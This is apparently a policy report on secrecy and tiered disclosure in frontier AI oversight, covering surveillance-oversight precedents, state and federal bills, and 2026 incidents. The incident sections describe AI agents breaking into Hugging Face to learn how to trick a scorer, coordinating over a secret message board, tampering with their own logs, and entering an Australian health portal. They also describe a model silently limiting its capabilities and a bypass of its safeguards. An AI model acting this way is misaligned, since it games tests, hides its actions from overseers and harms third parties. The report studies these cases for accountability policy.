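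Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* nevertheless quotes Williams insisting that the Board's independent oversight had not ended. In April 2026 the Board's staff published a favorable report on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The report warned that the FBI might be searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The Board replied that it was following rules its members adopted in 2024, when they still had a quorum.

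The staff can still criticize an agency. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a later report which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and had little effect on how the FBI used its resources.

Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the appeal. The court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the job protections of Federal Trade Commission members and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to National Law Review's *End of the Line*.

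In November, the two members' lawyer told the appeals court that Congress had meant the Board to be independent when it moved the Board out of the Executive Office of the President (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If the members lose, Congress will find it harder to create an AI oversight board whose members a president cannot dismiss.

Other overseers are vulnerable too. Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. That March he revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A judge restored the clearance in December, but the government appealed, and the appeals court spent much of its hearing on whether judges may review such decisions, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. An AI expert who needed a clearance to review secret tests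 could lose it the same way.

A president cannot dismiss members of Congress, and they have more leverage when a law is about to expire. In June 2026 Democrats blocked the renewal of Section 702 because they objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. McDaniel (2026), in *Trump nominates Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*, reported that the law was lapsing as a result but expected little practical effect at first. If a law on secret AI assessments had an expiry date, legislators could similarly refuse to renew it until officials answered their questions.

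### Parliament and judges in the UK

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, which appoints them from the Prime Minister's nominees. Ministers can refuse to give the committee some sensitive information, and the Prime Minister sees its reports before publication and can require redactions. The published reports mark each redaction with asterisks, so readers know where something is missing. The committee sent its report on Russia to the Prime Minister in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

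Under a 2016 law, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications normally needs prior approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies afterwards, whereas the American surveillance court has no inspectors of its own. A panel of technical experts advises the office.

Even so, the British judges depend partly on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 the head of the commissioners' office found that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had handled some intercepted data unlawfully. MI5 had known about the problem for at least a year before it told him.

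### What AI oversight could borrow

An AI overseer would first need technical staff with security clearances. They would have to run a model and design new tests, whereas members of Congress had only a five-page paper on the telephone program. This would require secure computers, salaries that can attract people from AI companies, and a clearance process that the agency under review does not control.

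Advocates could argue against the government in secret proceedings. If the NSA designated a model as a covered frontier model, the developer might want an earlier release while the public might want stricter safeguards, so one lawyer could not represent both. The advocates would need the whole file, help from technical experts and a right to appeal. To save time, officials could call on them only for new rules and disputed decisions, where the former surveillance judges wanted to hear opposing views.

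Auditors would need full access to models and engineers as well as documents. The NSA's descriptions of its own system to the court were sometimes incomplete or wrong, and an AI company could make the same mistake. Illinois will give auditors broad access to developers' documents, but the developers will pay the auditors. The government pays an inspector general, who can also investigate the officials who receive the reports. After *Slaughter*, Congress might protect such auditors better by placing them under its own authority, as it does the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

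A duty to report non-compliance could cover small failures as well as disasters. After 2009 the NSA told the surveillance court about an email sent to the wrong person, a report filed on a Monday instead of the previous Friday, and nearly 3,000 files kept beyond the five-year limit. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires developers to report only a few kinds of serious incident. A broader duty would require automatic logs, because companies do not always know what their AI agents are doing. It would also need a heavier penalty for concealing a failure than for reporting one.

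AI test results would have to be declassified much sooner than most intelligence because they go out of date quickly. American officials normally classify a document for ten years, or up to 25 if it is especially sensitive. For an AI test result, the deadline could be six months after the public gains access to the model. An official who wanted to keep the result secret for longer would have to persuade someone outside the agency. The rule would need exceptions for test questions and unfixed software flaws.

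Some of the overseers' main powers would not apply to private companies. Congress can cut the NSA's budget but not OpenAI's. The surveillance court has power because the government needs its permission, but an American developer does not need a licence to release a model. Without a new law, a court for AI could review what officials do, such as delaying a release or classifying a result, but not the developer's own decisions.

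The government may also be a poor check on AI companies because it is one of their customers. An agency that judges how well a model can hack might want to use the same model for its own operations.

There are also more people at risk, and they live in more countries. American surveillance law mainly protects Americans and people in the United States, and patients in a Brazilian hospital cannot vote for the senators who oversee the NSA. A foreign testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could provide a second opinion, but only if it had access to the model before release.

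## What withholding has cost accountability in AI

### Redactions that developers judge for themselves

Intelligence committees and surveillance judges can read national security material withheld from the public, but in California, nobody outside an AI company routinely reads the passages it removes from its safety framework. Two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois would let developers decide for themselves what to hide as a trade secret.

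Hattingh points out that trade secret law can cover test procedures, the knowledge that a method does not work, and even the fact that a company has reached a particular capability. In his example, a developer invents an efficient test that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was hard enough. A company could also claim a trade secret on doubtful grounds, since often only a court can settle whether the claim is valid.

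SB 53 solves part of this problem by making developers note and justify each redaction, but a valid trade secret can stay hidden no matter how much the public needs it. Hattingh wanted an exception for information that people need to understand a catastrophic risk. He also wanted developers to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them. California adopted neither idea.

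He worried that generous rules now would make stricter ones harder to pass later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, which the government may not take without compensation. Whether a forced disclosure counts as a taking depends largely on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had given the EPA under a promise of secrecy, but not data it supplied after a new law had removed the promise. An AI developer that had redacted its test methods for ten years could argue that SB 53 had led it to expect they would stay secret.

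Developers' contracts may push them towards secrecy too. Martinez notes in the American University Business Law Review that developers often license other companies' data under confidentiality agreements. A developer could breach an agreement by redacting too little, or face a penalty under SB 53 by redacting too much.

There seems to be no public count of the redactions developers have made under SB 53. The best-known disputes over their documents in 2026 concerned text readers could see. The 319-page system card for Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, disclosed that the model would silently limit its capabilities in some cases, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic soon backed down (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). If Anthropic had redacted the passage as a detail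 of its safeguards, users might never have known to complain.

### How the facts of the Hugging Face attack came out

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face in stages over six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken in; the company did not know whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, during an internal test |
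| 28 July | OpenAI | The product whose flaw let the models reach the internet, and their use of four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A detailed technical account, including code |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated through a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups | A 91-page analysis of the events of 7 to 13 July |

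The first delay was mostly due to ignorance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. After Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI recognized its role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A strict reporting deadline could not have helped before then, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

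After 21 July, OpenAI controlled most of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail within days, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found this mostly wrong. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

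This correction matters for safety because testers who believed the first account might have tried to prevent another attack by hiding the answers better, which would have left the agents' main motive in place. METR and Redwood could correct the account because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. For five weeks, researchers without that access had to work from OpenAI's explanation.

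Some gaps remained even in August. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents, so outsiders could not judge how far its instructions had encouraged them to cheat. It also asked METR and Redwood to examine only one week, although activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. Axios drew attention to earlier warning signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded that some of them could have triggered a faster response, which means the outside review did not cover the whole period in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

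### Whether any law required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the think tank Institute for Law & AI, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. (This is Mackenzie Arnold, not the political scientist who compared AI laboratories to nuclear facilities.) New York's law was not yet in force and Illinois had only just passed its law, but all three define a critical safety incident the same way.

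Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the attack hurt nobody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably happened outside such a test, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August analysis provided strong evidence that they had, because it showed that the agents had tampered with their own activity logs. The increase in catastrophic risk is still the hardest condition to meet. Stronger hacking ability adds to the danger, but the attack fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar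 damage that the laws describe.

A developer may therefore need to investigate an event to find out whether it has to report it. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected or revealing events even when nobody has been harmed. The current laws accept very short reports, so a report from OpenAI could have fully complied and still left out the agents' motive, the prompt and the earlier warning signs.

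### The files on Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public health spending entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not reached any patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay in disclosure from government documents released in November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

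For 83 days, Services Australia had no reason to search its logs for this intruder or check what else it had touched. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He called its response "not good enough" and agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

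Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI and said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). His government then accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behavior immediately, and that a new regulator will be able to test models and penalize companies. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

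California's law would not have solved Australia's problem. The breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it in California. Any report would have gone to the state's disaster agency, which has no duty to warn a foreign government. A law designed to inform regulators can easily leave out victims, who usually need the information most urgently.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

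Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also develops its own AI models, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards.

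On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

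The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company it needs a license for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere and did not explain which military uses it feared. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never sees the weights or the source code.

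#### What users, competitors and Congress could contest

One user, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

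Competitors could not tell what standard they had to meet. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If that is right, the Commerce Department's reasoning might also have covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model that anyone could use. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and officials published no tests that would have let outsiders check it.

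Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent the Commerce Secretary 12 questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They offered to hear sensitive answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was not a good reason to refuse to answer.

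At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and insisted that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the issue. When asked who had analyzed the models, he pointed to CAISI. Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public still could not read whatever evidence it had.

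The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case how to avoid or end a suspension.

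Supporters of the order emphasize speed. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* defends the controls as a way to keep dangerous hacking tools from China and other rivals. If officials had spent three weeks preparing a public justification, a foreign intelligence service could have used the bypass in the meantime. This is a fair argument for acting first and explaining later, but a much weaker one for leaving the explanation incomplete after Anthropic had blocked the technique.

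### When delay protected people

The Hugging Face case also includes an example of useful secrecy. OpenAI's models had reached the internet through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw not yet known to the software's maker. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the flaw existed and what type of product it was in, and said it was working with the maker on a fix. It named the product, Artifactory, a week later. Other companies that ran Artifactory were presumably vulnerable too, and attackers would have known where to look if OpenAI had named it at once.

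During the delay, customers could not tell that they should restrict access to that product. But the harm from a week's delay was fairly small, and someone was using the time to fix the problem. Hugging Face similarly published a short warning on 16 July and the code about two weeks later. Both companies disclosed that something had happened while withholding technical details.

OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case is harder to defend. It could have privately emailed Services Australia to check the portal's logs without helping an attacker. Kwon told the committee that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar sequence for reporting laws, with a brief notice when speed matters and a fuller report after the developer has contained the incident.

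Officials also had some reason to withhold Amazon's exact prompts while Anthropic worked on the new filter. But the benefit was limited, because both models were offline and Anthropic had publicly described the technique on the first day as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates such bypasses by what they let an attacker do, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to discover. With such a scale, officials could publish how serious they considered a bypass without revealing the prompts.

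### Security secrecy, commercial secrecy and gaps in the law

National security secrecy did the clearest damage in the Fable case, where it left a company, its customers and its rivals guessing about a decision that affected them. Classification was not the main obstacle, since nothing public suggests that the letter was classified, and the department could have published its criteria without revealing how it tests models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recommends that Congress set testing standards and decide who is accountable for them, which would give critics standards to hold officials to.

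Commercial secrecy is the hardest of the three to measure. If a company wrongly redacts a test method, the only trace may be a short note in its safety framework, and nobody outside the company can compare that note with the missing text. OpenAI left no note when it omitted its prompt, because no law required the report in which the note would have appeared. The shortage of documented abuses is therefore weak evidence that developers redact honestly.

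Gaps in the law explain most of what went wrong in the two OpenAI cases. The law left disclosure to OpenAI's discretion, so the company could stay silent about Medicare without invoking a trade secret or national security. If the law had required OpenAI to notify victims promptly, Services Australia could have found out several weeks sooner. Narrower redaction rules would have made no difference to the agency.

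The US government also lacks full information about unreleased models. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside AI companies were about two months ahead of those the public could use. Executive Order 14409 mainly covers models that a developer plans to release, and the June order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign employee whom the June order barred from Mythos 5 could in principle have used a stronger, unreleased successor, and officials might not have known that the successor existed.

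## Proposals that split information between the public and cleared reviewers

Tiered disclosure gives the public, regulators and cleared reviewers different levels of detail about the same matter. With it, the Commerce Department could have published its reasons for suspending Fable 5 in June and shown Amazon's exact prompts only to Anthropic and a few cleared congressional staff.

Splitting the information offers something to all three sides of the dispute over secrecy. Supporters of publication get a public version that explains every omission, supporters of confidential reporting get a regulator that sees the details, and supporters of classified handling can keep the most dangerous methods under state secrecy rules. Most of the disagreement among current proposals is about who should decide what belongs in each tier.

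### Export controls as a precedent

De Mooy wants AI reviews to be modeled on American export controls because those controls have split information this way for decades. Officials publish performance thresholds and classify their assessment methods. For encryption, one threshold is a key length of 56 bits. An exporter can check a product's key length in its specifications without learning anything about how the NSA breaks codes.

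The Commerce Department's 2023 rules for AI chips set a threshold of 4,800 for "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

Published thresholds also show companies how to stay below them. After the department published its first limits for AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections between chips. The department revised its limits a year later to cover those versions. Officials who publish a threshold therefore have to be ready to revise it.

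Hacking ability is harder to define than key length because a model's score depends on the test. A public threshold would therefore work better for choosing which models to review than for making the final judgment. For instance, officials could announce that they will review any model that takes over a particular simulated company network without human help. A developer could run that simulation during training and know months before release whether to expect a review. In the review, the NSA would use its classified benchmark to decide how dangerous the model was. A developer might weaken its model for the public test, so officials would also need a way to review models that didn't meet the threshold.

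De Mooy also proposes publishing the rules of the review. Officials would have a deadline, and the developer could release the model if they missed it. Each review would end in one of a few set outcomes with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another government authority.

### The main tools and the failures they address

A confidential annex keeps one sensitive paragraph from making a whole document secret. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, would have let developers move sensitive details from their public safety frameworks into a technical annex and required them to describe and justify what they left out. But the draft's rules on frameworks don't name anyone who must receive the annex, so it could have stayed inside the company.

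California already requires developers to give written reasons for their redactions, which makes it harder to remove embarrassing text without anyone noticing. But a reason is hard to check without the missing text. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make developers send officials an unredacted copy of every publication they redact, so that officials could compare the reason with the text.

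Delayed publication suits information that is dangerous only for a while, such as a test result for an unreleased model. SB 53 can require a transparency report even when only a few trusted partners receive the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer postpone publication if the partners had to keep the model confidential for security reasons. The developer would still have to give officials the report by the time the partners received the model.

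Auditors with full access can find faults that don't appear in documents, such as a test that was too easy. The FRONTIER Act would license "independent verification organizations" to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems at the largest developers. These organizations would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company follows the rules and its own framework. They would have to disclose in their reports any important limits a developer placed on their access.

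The Federation of American Scientists wants research centers such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to review classified tests. The Federation acknowledges that another reviewer would add time and cost, but argues that these centers already have the contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

Annual statistics would show whether officials were using their powers. De Mooy wants the government to publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how each one ended. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to send Congress and the President a yearly report with anonymized information on incidents, but not to publish it. California's equivalent report will be public.

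The AI Incident Reporting Act, another bill that De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident. This addresses the danger that an agency receives a warning and does nothing, but it would help only if the developer had reported the incident.

### What the current proposals would require

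The FRONTIER Act developed from the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by the same two sponsors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, that draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and risk reports, and directed CAISI to certify their auditors. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* found the draft's transparency and incident rules very similar to those in the state laws, but with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override those state laws. Representative Scott Peters, who had supported the draft, presented the FRONTIER Act as an improved bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

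The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A new risk board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to count. Its members would include outside experts, all with top secret clearances, and it could meet in private to discuss classified or proprietary information.

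The table compares the two bills with the law already in force in California.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | The same, plus redacted reports by auditors | A database of anonymized incidents |
| What officials receive | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | The same, plus unredacted copies of redacted publications | The model itself, and voluntary incident reports |
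| Outside reviewers | None required | Licensed auditors | Cleared experts on the risk board |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | For incidents, the identity of those affected; for research at the NSA's test site, classified or proprietary information |
| Who reviews the withholding | The Attorney General, by going to court | For auditors' assessments, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, within 30 days of an official's request | Nobody named |

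The FRONTIER Act also defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than the state laws do. A developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But the report would have gone to the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the victim.

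The bill would also replace secret suspensions like the one that took Fable 5 offline. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and then a renewable final order. The developer could demand a hearing and see all the information behind the order. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and the reasons for lifting any order, but not provisional orders, so the public might never hear of one that expired without a final order.

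Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. Developers would publish safety plans and model reports and send incident reports to the Commerce Department. Registered evaluators would review them regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. That requirement would put the evidence before someone outside the executive branch earlier than the FRONTIER Act would. It would also protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Since the draft is private, outsiders cannot check what it would let developers redact.

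Tiered disclosure would also suit the October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation on AI used to build AI. DiMolfetta describes the proposal as a way to give Washington a closer look at this work. A developer could publish a broad range for the share of its research done by AI, tell the regulator which tasks run without human supervision, and let auditors inspect the logs.

Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Trahan has since been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build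 their successors. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

Trahan's changes could also affect whether California can enact the recommendations it published on 18 November, which are not yet law. These include safety standards, testing and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. Her new version would reportedly override only weaker state laws, so California could still adopt stricter ones.

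### A worked example

Suppose the July text of the FRONTIER Act is in force. On 1 March, one of the largest developers finds that an unreleased model can take over a well-defended company network without human help. The developer's auditor reads the test results and concludes on 10 March that the developer's safeguards are no longer adequate, but does not consider a catastrophe imminent. The developer gives the model to trusted partners in confidence on 15 April and releases it to the public on 1 June.

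| Reader | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | By 10 March | The full results, with access to staff and systems |
| Regulator | By 17 March | The auditor's findings and recommended changes |
| Regulator | By 7 April | The developer's response, and the auditor's opinion of it |
| Regulator | By 15 April | The unredacted transparency report |
| Public | By 1 June | The transparency report, with reasons for any redactions |
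| Legislator | By 1 June | The same as the public |

The public would also get a redacted version of the auditor's next regular assessment. Auditors must produce one at least every six months, and the developer then has 30 days to publish it. If the previous assessment was on 1 January, the public might have to wait until 31 July.

The regulator depends heavily on the auditor in this example. A dangerous test result is not a critical safety incident under the bill, so the developer would not have to report it within 72 hours. Under Ball's draft, however, it was an incident when a model first crossed a dangerous capability threshold. If Congress combined that definition with the 72-hour deadline, the regulator would learn of the result by 4 March.

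The legislator would learn little. The bill requires notice to four congressional committees within three days of an emergency order, but here the Secretary has not issued one. If the auditor had considered the risk imminent, it would have had to alert the Secretary by 13 March. If the Secretary had then issued a provisional order on 16 March, the committees would have been notified by 19 March. Some legislators might hear informally, but that is a poor substitute for a legal right to the information. According to Lau and colleagues, a new House caucus on AI safety plans to respond to incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

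A hospital's IT manager would hear nothing official until June. The regulator could fix this with a short warning in March that attacks on defended networks were about to get easier, along with advice on what to update first. The warning would not have to name the company or the model.

### How tiered disclosure can fail

A public summary can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose the model never completed the attack on a small computing budget but succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on a large one. The developer could write that the model had failed under standard test conditions. The FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly creating a false impression in a transparency report, but only someone who had seen both results would notice the false impression. Auditors would have to certify that their assessments are accurate, but the developer would write the public summary. Requiring the auditor to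 sign the summary too would take very little extra work.

Tiers can also drift towards secrecy. An official who publishes something harmful may lose a job, whereas one who withholds something harmless rarely faces any consequences. Several parts of the FRONTIER Act would make this drift easier:

- "Risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover almost any description of a safeguard.
- A developer could postpone a transparency report for as long as every user of the model had signed a confidentiality agreement.
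- Only officials could ask for a review of a redaction, and the Under Secretary who decided would be an appointee of the Commerce Secretary.
- Auditors' reports in government hands would be exempt from FOIA.

A court might not uphold the FRONTIER Act's FOIA exemption as written. Since 2009, a new statute has counted under Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites that exemption, and the FRONTIER Act cites only FOIA as a whole. Warner's bill includes the required citation.

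Congress could reduce the drift by setting an end date for every delay and letting journalists and researchers request reviews. De Mooy proposes a public log of waivers and extensions, and an expiry date for the whole scheme if officials repeatedly fail to report. Employees could also help, since they are the most likely to notice an unjustified redaction. But Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anyone could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill doesn't protect employees who do so from being fired.

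Warner's bill would give the NSA access to the weights of every American frontier model shortly before release, which would make the agency's test site an unusually valuable target for spies. Inspecting models at the companies' own sites would be safer for the weights, though the NSA might not want to run classified tests on a company's computers.

Security clearances can favor large firms. Warner's bill would create a trial program for sharing intelligence with AI companies that supply the government. The NSA could choose participants partly by whether they have cleared staff, which a start-up is less likely to have. The bill forbids choosing companies in a way that gives one an advantage over another, but companies with cleared staff already have an advantage. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organizations had early access to frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists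 wants NIST to write the missing criteria for choosing these organizations and to base them on what an organization does. Warner's bill would also have the Commerce Secretary sponsor clearances for the outside experts on the risk board. Offering the same help to small developers and auditors would let them compete for access without already having government contracts.
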